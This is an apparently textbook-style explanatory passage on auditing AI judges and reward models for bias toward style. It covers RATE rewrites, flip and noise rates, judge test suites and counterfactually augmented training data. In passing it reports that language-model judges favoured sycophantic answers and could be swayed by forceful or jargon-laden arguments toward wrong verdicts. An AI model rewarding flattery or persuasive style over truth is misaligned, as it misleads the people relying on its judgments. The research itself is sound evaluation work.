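To test whether RATE gives the right answer, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. The table gives a reward model's scores for two of the reviews, and V or C marks whether each version begins with a vowel or a consonant.

| Version | Review with typing errors | Review without errors |
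|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 (V) | −5.2 (C) |
| First rewrite | −5.6 (C) | −5.2 (V) |
| Second rewrite | −5.6 (V) | −5.1 (C) |

The first review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening "It", as instructed, and also corrected the spelling, which nobody had asked for. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of a vowel is therefore

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0.

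The reward model seems to dislike vowels, when in fact it dislikes typing errors. The second rewrite restored "It" and kept the correct spelling, so RATE gives

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

For the review without errors, the single-rewrite estimate is 0 and RATE gives −0.1. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". This altered the facts of the story, but both rewrites contain the new facts, so they have little effect on the difference. The naive estimate from these two reviews is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, the worst of the three estimates.

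### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are right on average, and approach the true effects as the number of texts grows, under two assumptions:

1. The off-target features of a rewritten text follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite changed the attribute.
2. Off-target features add to the score separately, so that score = A(tone, content) + B(off-target features).

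The proof starts with a confident original, whose first rewrite scores A(plain, content) + B₁ and whose second scores A(confident, content) + B₂. By the first assumption, B₁ and B₂ are equal on average, so subtracting the first score from the second leaves the effect of tone on the score for that content. By the second assumption, this effect would be the same with the original's off-target features.

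The first assumption allows the rewriter's unintended changes to vary, but it fails if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a rewriter deletes caveats whenever it makes an argument confident and inserts them whenever it makes one plain. A judge that ignores tone but awards a point for a caveat will score every confident version one point lower. RATE then reports an effect of −1 for tone, and using more arguments does not correct the error.

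Similarly, in one of the published samples, when asked to make a positive answer negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into a list of what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when a second rewrite restored both the positive sentiment and the original claim. RATE counts the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the first rewrite also reversed the meaning.

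The second assumption fails when an off-target feature changes how a judge treats the attribute. For example, a judge might be especially harsh on arguments that are both confident and badly spelled.

| | Plain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| With typing errors | 6 | 4 |
| Without typing errors | 7 | 7 |

If all the originals contain typing errors, a confident tone lowers their scores by 2. A rewriter that always corrects spelling satisfies the first assumption, but RATE then compares two scores of 7 and reports no effect. Zero is the correct effect for text without typing errors, so it may be the relevant one if the judge will mostly score a chatbot's well-spelled answers, but it is wrong for a judge of forum posts.

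RATE also works only if the second rewrite restores the attribute. In another published sample, GPT-4o made a helpful answer unhelpful by reducing a list of five hit songs to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make the answer helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier introduction but listed no songs. The single-rewrite estimate for this text is 0.043, and RATE's is 0.009. RATE's estimate is less accurate because it compares two unhelpful answers.

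An auditor can look for such problems by comparing the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites. If the rewrites changed only the attribute, the two sets of scores would have the same distribution. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift on chatbot answers, so off-target changes were affecting the scores. Such a shift is a reason to avoid the single-rewrite estimate, but it does not invalidate RATE, which allows for off-target changes if they are the same in both directions.

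### What the tests found

In the full experiment with vowels and typing errors, Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words step by step. The naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero with each increase, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

They then measured the effect of length on a small sentiment classifier, whose score should not depend on a review's length. In about 9,000 film reviews, they raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%, and lowered it among the negative ones to match. The naive estimate rose as the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate did not.

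In a third test, they measured the effect of helpfulness on a general reward model's scores, where the true effect was unknown but probably positive. As they made helpful answers more likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant. RATE's estimate was the steadier. An auditor can run the same kind of test on other data without knowing the true effect. If an estimate shifts when only the mix of texts changes, the off-target changes are probably not cancelling out.

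On several leading reward models of the time, the naive method produced much larger effect estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison. They also compared a reward model with a successor designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. RATE's estimates showed less improvement on length than the naive method's did, and suggested that the successor might have started to penalise complexity.

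The published RATE samples help to explain the result for length. Eight are randomly chosen answers, four long and four short, from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, with a reward model's scores for each original and its two rewrites. Averaged over these eight, the naive effect of length is 0.014, the single-rewrite effect is 0.019 and the RATE effect is 0.002. All four short answers scored higher after GPT-4o lengthened them, and still scored higher than the originals after it shortened them again. One began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters. back then", without capital letters, and both rewrites turned it into tidy prose. Most of the gain from the first rewrite therefore seems to have come from polish rather than length.

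Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect. In the larger experiment, GPT-4o received only a general instruction to make each answer longer or shorter, so RATE measures the effect of whatever mixture of padding and detail GPT-4o adds and removes. A reward model that raises scores for padding but lowers them for some other part of the mixture could show little effect overall.

### A zero is only an average

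Tone can change a judge's score on every pair and still have an average effect of zero when the increases and decreases cancel out, as with one of the invented judges earlier. Even with perfect rewrites, RATE would estimate no effect of tone for that judge.

Looking at RATE's individual differences does not solve this problem. For the eight forum answers, the differences range from −0.009 to +0.010, with five positive and three negative. The reward model may reward length in some answers and penalize it in others, or GPT-4o may have made different off-target changes in its two rewrites. These changes cancel only on average, so a single difference reflects both length and off-target changes. To test invariance on individual texts, an auditor needs pairs with very few off-target changes, such as carefully checked edits or mechanical ones.

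Even a precise edit changes wording as well as the attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence without changing the gender, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the 14.9% may reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

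They therefore recommend making a control paraphrase for each edited text. The paraphrase keeps the original's meaning and attribute but changes about the same share of the words as the edit does. A language model gets up to 50 attempts to match that share to within half a percentage point. If none succeeds, they use the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target share, so that the control doesn't change more of the text than the edit does. For the boiling-water argument, the auditor would have three texts: the plain original, a confident version, and a second plain version with about as many words changed. A judge that responds to confidence in particular should change its verdict more often between the original and the confident version than between the two plain ones.

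## Running the audit and reading the result

The auditor first gives the judge each text twice, unchanged, and counts how often the verdict differs. Without this noise rate, the auditor cannot tell a judge that responds to tone from one that is inconsistent. The auditor then runs the presentation pairs, followed by the substance pairs, which show whether a judge is insensitive to tone only because it is insensitive to most of the text.

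The auditor has to use the same model version, prompt and sampling settings throughout, and the same program to extract the verdict from the judge's reply. That program can distort results unnoticed. In the debate experiments of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program counted any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for answer A. The researchers had saved neither the replies nor a record of the failures, so they could not tell how much of a large rise in accuracy came from the debate itself. An auditor should count unreadable replies separately and calculate flips only from pairs in which both verdicts are readable.

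### What to measure

The flip rate is the share of presentation pairs on which the verdict changes. For a judge that gives scores, let d be the score of an argument's confident version minus the score of its plain version. Then

- mean shift = average of d
- mean absolute shift = average of |d|.

The mean shift is what a writer gains by making every plain argument confident. The mean absolute shift also counts the arguments that lose points. A writer that picks the better tone for each argument gains

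(mean absolute shift + mean shift) / 2.

For the invented judge whose scores rose by 2 on half the arguments and fell by 2 on the rest, this gives (2 + 0) / 2, the 1-point gain found earlier. Random noise inflates the mean absolute shift but not the mean shift, so the auditor should average several scores for each text or also report the mean absolute shift between repeated scores of the same text.

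Sensitivity to substance is the share of substance pairs on which the judge gets both versions right. *Judging the Judges* shows why this measure should be reported with the other figures. Three of its five judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But when one answer was cut short, all five chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time, so they were not choosing by length alone.

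### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor tests a judge on 200 arguments, half of them true, each written once in a plain tone and once in a confident one. The auditor runs the judge twice on all 400 texts, and also runs it on 200 substance pairs, each a sound argument and a copy with a false conclusion.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rate on identical texts | 20 of 400 (5%) | 3% to 8% |
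| Flip rate on presentation pairs | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8% to 17% |
| Accepted only when confident | 20 | – |
| Accepted only when plain | 4 | – |
| Change in acceptance rate | +8 points | +3 to +13 points |
| Mean shift on a ten-point scale | +0.3 | – |
| Mean absolute shift | 0.7 (0.4 on identical texts) | – |
| Both versions right on substance pairs | 160 of 200 (80%) | 74% to 85% |

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

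1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.045,

so the flip rate is 12%, plus or minus 4.5 points. The table uses the Wilson interval, a refinement that behaves better when the rate is close to zero.

If tone had no effect, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least 20 of 24 flips would then favour the same tone is about 0.0015, so the judge almost certainly favours confidence. This is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs where the verdict changed. The other 176 pairs still matter for the size of the effect, because 16 extra acceptances are 8% of 200 arguments but would be 16% of 100.

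**Noise.** The flip rate exceeds the noise rate by 7 points. To interpret that difference, suppose the judge accepts an argument with probability p when it is plain and q when it is confident. Two separate readings, one in each tone, disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two readings of the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) if it is plain and 2q(1 − q) if it is confident. Subtracting the average of those two noise rates leaves

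flip rate − noise rate = (p − q)².

The 7 points are therefore the average squared change in the probability of acceptance. They could come from 7% of arguments whose verdict always changes with tone, or from a change of about 26 percentage points on every argument. This calculation requires the auditor to measure noise in both tones. For example, if the judge accepts an argument 50% of the time when plain and 80% when confident, the verdict flips in half of all pairs, which is no more often than two verdicts on the plain version differ.

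A majority vote over several readings reduces noise, but it cannot correct bias, an error the judge makes every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on one benchmark only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes nearly always had the same errors.

If the correct answers are known, the audit can also measure how the flips affect the judge's accuracy, which the flip rate alone does not show. Suppose that 16 of the 20 arguments accepted only when confident are false, and that the four accepted only when plain are evenly split between true and false. Changing every argument from plain to confident then adds 14 wrong acceptances and 2 right ones, so the judge's accuracy falls by 6 points.

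An auditor who tests several attributes is more likely to find an effect by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With five attributes, the p-value for tone (0.0015) would be well below the strictest threshold (0.01). Several arguments about one question also provide less evidence than the same number about different questions, because a judge that misinterprets the question may fail on all of them. The auditor can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions and recalculates the result each time.

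A judge that shows no flips in 300 pairs could still have a flip rate of about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can rule out only rates much above 1%. With n pairs and no flips, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. At a 1% flip rate, if a writer produced 100,000 arguments during training, about 1,000 of them could receive verdicts that depended on tone.

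### Comparing judges with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people on the same pairs of answers. They chose five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used two rewrites by the RATE method to produce a version of each answer with more of the attribute and one with less. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

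Three people voted on each pair and could declare a tie. Online participants judged four of the attributes, while three of the researchers judged vagueness, because those questions required expertise. The models were four reward models and three language models that compared answers directly: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates:

- skew = share of pairs on which the model prefers the version with more of the attribute
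- miscalibration = share of pairs on which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with it on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. The three language models preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

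Two judges can choose sycophantic answers at similar rates and still disagree on individual pairs. If each chooses the sycophantic answer half the time, they could agree on every pair or on none. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

Some of the conflict must come from the human votes. For length, the published agreement score implies that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs with a majority. Three people tossing coins between two answers would agree 25% of the time, although the option of a tie makes full agreement rarer. For vagueness, all three voters agreed on about 57% of such pairs. Where voters barely agree, another three people might produce a different majority, and even an excellent judge would often conflict with the recorded one. The 39.4% is therefore hard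 to read as an error rate, but disagreement among voters does not explain why the models lean so consistently towards certain attributes.

### Zero effect or human preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a model's skew should match the human skew, which shows how much people prefer an attribute. Counterfactual invariance instead requires that the attribute have no effect, so a judge that must choose between two versions should choose each half the time. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions.

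| Attribute | Models prefer more of it | People prefer more of it | Against zero effect (50%) | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | Strong bias | Little or no bias |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Mild bias | Strong bias |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Little or no bias | Strong bias |

The human baseline makes sense when the target is how useful people find an answer. A list may be easier to use than a paragraph, and a judge that ignored the difference would be worse at predicting what readers want. Human votes also compensate for imperfect pairs. For example, the vague rewrites remove information, because GPT-4o was instructed to mention many aspects of a subject without enough detail. A judge that scored the vague and specific answers equally would miss this change in substance.

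The case for zero effect is stronger when judging truth, because style can mislead people too. In the detective debates described earlier, rewriting moved human verdicts towards the rewritten side whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues found that participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, against 63% for the others. Perhaps noticing the rhetoric made them discount it, or people who were already unconvinced looked harder for faults. Either way, "human preference" depends on which people vote and how carefully they read, so a judge trained to match inattentive readers would reward the tricks that work on them.

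For the judge of factual arguments, people are more useful for checking the pairs than for setting the target effect. The auditor can ask them whether the two versions make the same claims and give the same reasons, and expect zero effect if they do. For a judge of helpfulness, the auditor can also collect people's preferences between the versions and report how the judge's effect compares with both zero and those preferences.

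### Test suites for judges

Writing tests by hand takes time, so two groups automated the work in 2026. The Judge Reliability Harness, by Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, applies a fixed list of presentation and substance edits to any benchmark. It also repeats texts unchanged and, for graded tasks, writes new answers intended to earn each possible mark.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on two safety benchmarks, student essays and records of AI agents. For the agent records, they used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. Human reviewers then accepted the edits to the safety benchmarks and essays without changes. For the agent records, they had to revise 14 of the 16 edits meant to break the rules, mainly because the editing model's safety training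 interfered.

The table gives the average share of correct verdicts across the four judges.

| Test | FORTRESS (safety) | HarmBench (safety) | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| Paraphrased | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

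Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout generally did more harm than changes to wording, but only HarmBench shows this pattern clearly. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm than layout changes. On the essays, the judges did no better on identical copies (first row) than on most layout changes, so their low scores there may have little to do with layout.

The software compares each verdict with the expected one, so these figures also differ from flip rates. A judge that gives both versions of an essay the same wrong mark fails, even though the edit didn't change the mark. Most tests used about ten texts, and a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between 24% and 76%. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, had the best average on both safety benchmarks, but the samples are too small to establish a ranking.

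A fixed list has a further weakness, since the correct response to an edit depends on what the judge is grading. Formatting is irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it may matter for whether an email is professional. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) therefore used Claude Opus 5 to design separate tests for each judge. The model reads the judge's instructions, works out which abilities the task requires, and writes "recipes" that state an edit and its expected effect on the score. For a judge of toxicity, one recipe adds an insult without swear words to a neutral text. The test case added to a council document the remark that a residents' association works "at roughly the level of a daycare room". The toxicity score should not fall by more than a small allowance for noise.

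GPT-5.2 then checked the results on three questions, each decided by a majority of three votes: whether the recipe suits the judge's task, whether the edited text follows the recipe, and whether the expected effect applies to that text. Ludwick and Hsiao sampled ten cases per recipe and kept the recipe if at least six passed. They ran the Judge Reliability Harness on the same source texts, also with Claude Opus 5 and without human review.

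| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recipes across five judging tasks | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes suited to the task | 108 | 25 |
| Recipes that passed all checks | 77 | 21 |
| Recipes that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Recipes that found a fault, if all ten cases had to be valid | 8 | 7 |

SANE's advantage comes from having more recipes, since a similar share of each system's candidates passed (58% and 60%). That advantage almost disappears under the strictest standard. A recipe counted as finding a fault if a single case failed, and the judge read each text only once. If noise alone caused 5% of cases to fail, a recipe with ten cases would have a 40% chance of at least one failure. The allowance for noise should reduce that risk, and repeated readings would show by how much.

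A comparison with human labels gives better evidence for SANE. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how well each detected unfaithful summaries that people had labelled, then by how often each passed the generated tests. The two rankings agreed closely for SANE (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all for the Harness (0.10). SANE had 165 valid test cases for this task and the Harness had 55, so part of the gap may reflect the number of tests. No person checked the cases in either set, and three votes from one model may repeat the same mistake.

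### When the explanation changes but the verdict does not

Developers often read a judge's explanation to check its verdict, so Tapwal and colleagues audited both the verdicts and the explanations. They gave five small open-weight judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of summaries that one language model had written to mean the same thing. In some tests they added labels naming a language model or an older program as the author, swapped those labels, or used an uninformative badge. In others they padded one summary or made its tone more assertive.

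When the prompt asked directly for a verdict, an assertive tone raised the share of verdicts favouring the assertive summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. The effect grew to 8 to 14 points when the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. It was at most 2 points when the judges had to write notes with quoted evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Padding had almost the same effects.

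By an automatic measure, 48% to 67% of the explanations under the direct prompt also echoed the assertive cue, far more than the share of verdicts that changed. A judge with a low flip rate could therefore still give reasons partly influenced by tone, and a developer who relied on them might mistake assertiveness for precision.

The results for labels are harder to interpret. Under the direct prompt, all the movement in verdicts was toward the labels when they were correct, but almost none was when they were swapped. Judges that simply followed the labels should have done so both times. After seeing swapped labels and then the correct ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. However, the judges were never asked to reconsider without new labels, so some of those changes may have come from being asked twice. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals.

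### Debate judges

No published audit appears to have measured how often language-model judges of debates change their verdict when the style of one side's argument changes but its substance does not. The closest work is a human study by Liu and colleagues, and its design would suit such an audit. They kept one side's speeches fixed and regenerated the other side's, using the same evidence for most styles. They also rewrote the right and the wrong side equally often, which separates the effect of style from the effect of being right.

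They also recorded verdicts from six language models, but these cannot provide a fair flip rate because the selection of rewrites, mentioned earlier, also excluded any that moved a model away from the rewritten side. The published flips therefore all go one way. The verdicts do show that a rewrite can change a model's answer. In one story, five of the six models identified the culprit in the original debate, and none did after the side accusing an innocent suspect adopted professional jargon.

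An audit should control for speaking order as well as style, by running every debate in both orders. Human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could be due to the stories.

Two other studies address parts of the problem. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 still favoured the side supporting the motion after the researchers shuffled the labels. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one model neutrally explained the correct answer to a question while another argued forcefully for a false one. The share of wrong verdicts, weighted by the judge's confidence, was generally lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words.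 As in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the wrong side was always the forceful one, so the cause of the errors is unclear.

A debate judge also has to check the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of debaters and judges on code and logic problems. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judges verified far fewer claims once a critic joined in. The paper proposes checking before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. Restyled arguments would be a useful additional test, because a judge that has stopped verifying claims has little except presentation on which to base its decision.

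### What a pass allows one to conclude

A pass means the auditor found low sensitivity to these edits, on these texts, for this version of the judge. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) is a good example of how to report one. Its judges had to find the step where a record of work went wrong, and the researchers paraphrased the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 found 174 of the errors before the paraphrase and 178 after it, a rise of 1.4 percentage points (interval −2.2 to +4.9). Readers can use the interval to see how large an effect the test could have missed. As a control, the researchers also paraphrased the step before the error. They counted how many individual answers changed, because equal numbers of gains and losses would leave accuracy the same.

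The result covers only the edits in the test. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues described earlier, for example, the judges usually resisted assertive wording but often accepted invented citations.

A pass also doesn't transfer to a new version of the judge, even a more capable one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the latest of four MiniMax models changed its verdict more often than the other three when two answers swapped places. The differences were small enough to be chance, but the upgrade clearly hadn't removed the problem. Moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one benchmark but left it almost unchanged on another (78% and 77%). An auditor should therefore keep the pairs and rerun them whenever the model, the prompt or the program that reads the verdicts changes. If the judge is training a writer, the auditor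 also needs new pairs made from the writer's latest arguments, because training may have produced a style that was rare in the original texts.

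## Training on minimal edits that change the correct label

An audit may show that a judge misses substantive changes or relies on features that only correlate with the correct label. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is meant to correct both faults by training the judge on pairs of texts in which a small edit changes the correct label. These edits can break misleading associations that nobody has noticed, but they can also teach a model to ignore whatever the editors didn't change.

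### How crowdworkers made the first set

Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 film reviews, half of them positive, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection. Two crowdworkers per review separately edited it to reverse its opinion, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm, or recast a fact as something hoped for by writing that a film's world was "supposed to be" fantastic.

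The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. For 60 reviews they accepted neither revision. For each of the other 2,440 they kept one revision, chosen at random, and they split the resulting pairs of original and revised reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Two workers who edited the same review often changed different words. Of all the positions that either worker changed, both changed 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest.

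A second set used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). Workers made four new pairs from each original by editing each sentence in turn to fit each of the two other labels, leaving the other sentence unchanged. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreement. They discarded about 9% of the data and had 6,664 edited pairs left for training.

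### What the first classifiers learned

The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on the film reviews. The Bi-LSTM, a small network that reads text in both directions, learned only from these reviews, while BERT had already learned from a large body of other text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM on originals | Bi-LSTM on revisions | BERT on originals | BERT on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
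| 1,707 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones, and the one trained on revisions did badly on the originals. Training on both solved both problems, with 81.7% accuracy on the originals. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%, so even in 2019 the problem was smaller for a model with broader training.

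The last row separates the effect of the edits from the effect of having more data. When the extra examples were ordinary reviews, BERT did slightly better on original reviews but nine points worse on revisions. That comparison favours CAD, because the test revisions came from the same pool of workers as the training revisions. On reviews and posts from other sources, which make a fairer test, BERT still did better with CAD than with the same number of ordinary reviews: 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp.

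### Why editing the substance breaks a false link

A simple word-counting classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers had no reason to change either word when they reversed a reviewer's opinion. Each horror review therefore appeared once with each label, so the word no longer helped predict the label.

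The same would happen to tone in the 200 invented arguments described earlier if an editor wrote a copy of each argument that reversed the truth of its conclusion but kept its tone.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, original | 80 | 20 |
| Confident, edited | 20 | 80 |
| **All confident** | **100** | **100** |
| Plain, original | 40 | 60 |
| Plain, edited | 60 | 40 |
| **All plain** | **100** | **100** |

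In the combined set, tone, length, topic and any other feature that the edits leave unchanged give no information about truth. This includes features the developer never thought of, whereas the penalties described earlier work only on an attribute that the developer has named and measured. However, CAD only removes the benefit of relying on tone. No pair in the table contains the same argument in two tones, so this training does not directly require equal scores for both versions.

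Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to show when a classifier relies on such a clue in the first place. In terms of judging, let z be a writer's expertise, x₁ the quality of the reasons, x₂ the confidence of the tone, and y a reader's rating:

- x₁ = z + noise
- x₂ = z + noise
- y = x₁ + noise

Tone has no effect on the rating, but it shares a cause with the reasons. A least-squares prediction of y gives x₁ the weight

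[Var(x₂) × Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂) × Cov(x₂, y)] / [Var(x₁) × Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)²],

and exchanging x₁ and x₂ in the formula gives the weight of x₂. If z and each noise term have variance 1, then x₁ and x₂ each have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with y are 2 and 1. The weights are

- reasons: (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (2 × 2 − 1) = 1
- tone: (2 × 1 − 1 × 2) / (2 × 2 − 1) = 0.

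Now suppose the judge follows the reasons imperfectly, which adds another unit of noise to its reading of x₁. The variance of that reading rises to 3 and the covariances stay the same, so the weights become

- reasons: (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (3 × 2 − 1) = 0.6
- tone: (3 × 1 − 1 × 2) / (3 × 2 − 1) = 0.2.

The judge now partly substitutes tone for the reasons it cannot follow. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that learning from limited data has a similar effect to this noise, because a model never represents the meaning of a text perfectly.

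An editor who sets the quality of the reasons independently of the writer's expertise removes the correlation between x₁ and x₂. Tone then has zero covariance with both the reasons and the rating, so its weight is zero no matter how badly the judge reads the reasons. If the variance of x₁ is still 2, the weight on the reasons is 2/3.

In this model the text causes the label, as it does when the label is a vote. For a question with a known answer, the editor can instead imagine that the answer were different and write the argument that would have resulted. That also breaks the link between truth and tone. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is speculative, because real text isn't divided into two measured features.

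### A test with random words

The linear model implies that, if the words editors changed correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a real classifier rely more on spurious clues and do worse on data from elsewhere. Replacing the other words should have the opposite effect. In the example above, where the reasons already have a unit of noise, adding a unit of noise to tone moves the weights on reasons and tone from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.625 and 0.125.

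Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried this on the original film reviews, using an SVM (a simple classifier that counts words) and BERT. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the words of one kind.

| Words replaced in training | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the editors changed | about −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
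| All the others | about −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM behaved as the model predicts. BERT did not improve on Yelp, but it lost less than half as much when the edited words were left intact, even though reviews usually contain many more unedited words than edited ones. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used automatic methods to pick the words that seemed to influence a classifier most, so the human editors had evidently identified something those methods missed.

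A similar test on sentence pairs is harder to interpret. It used words that people had marked as relevant to the label, not words that editors had changed. Replacing the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy on other data sets by 21 to 32 points, and replacing the rest lowered it by 2 to 6. But the researchers had kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, so replacing the marked words often altered much more of the text than replacing the rest did.

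### No gain over equal amounts of ordinary data

The gains on film reviews did not carry over to sentence pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets: the 1,700 original pairs alone, those pairs with their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary pairs. They tested each model on MNLI, which covers more varied writing.

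Adding the edits to the original pairs improved accuracy, but adding the same number of ordinary pairs helped just as much. One likely reason is that the ordinary set was more varied. It contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences, while the edited set contained only 42,500 because an edited copy repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues conclude that if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

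One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the correct label. RoBERTa trained with the edits did worse on this test than RoBERTa trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors had strengthened an existing association between negation words and contradiction.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives evidence for that suspicion. Pairs with a negation word in the second sentence were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. Models trained on CAD were 55.7% accurate on pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs.

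They also found that the value of CAD depends on the amount of data and the strength of the model. On sentence pairs, CAD helped only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, ordinary data of the same size did better. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was about the same with CAD as with ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa's was lower with CAD (70.0% against 73.8%). A model that has already learned many of the relevant distinctions gains less from a few thousand edits.

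### When edits cover only part of what matters

Joshi and He attribute these failures mainly to a lack of variety in the edits. In one of their examples, an editor reverses the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" in a sentence about two children "eating something". A model trained only on such edits can learn to compare verbs and ignore everything else. It may then miss a change from "two children" to "three children", which also reverses the label.

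To test this, they sorted the SNLI edits by type, then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training edits | Accuracy on single-word replacements | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Single-word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
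| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
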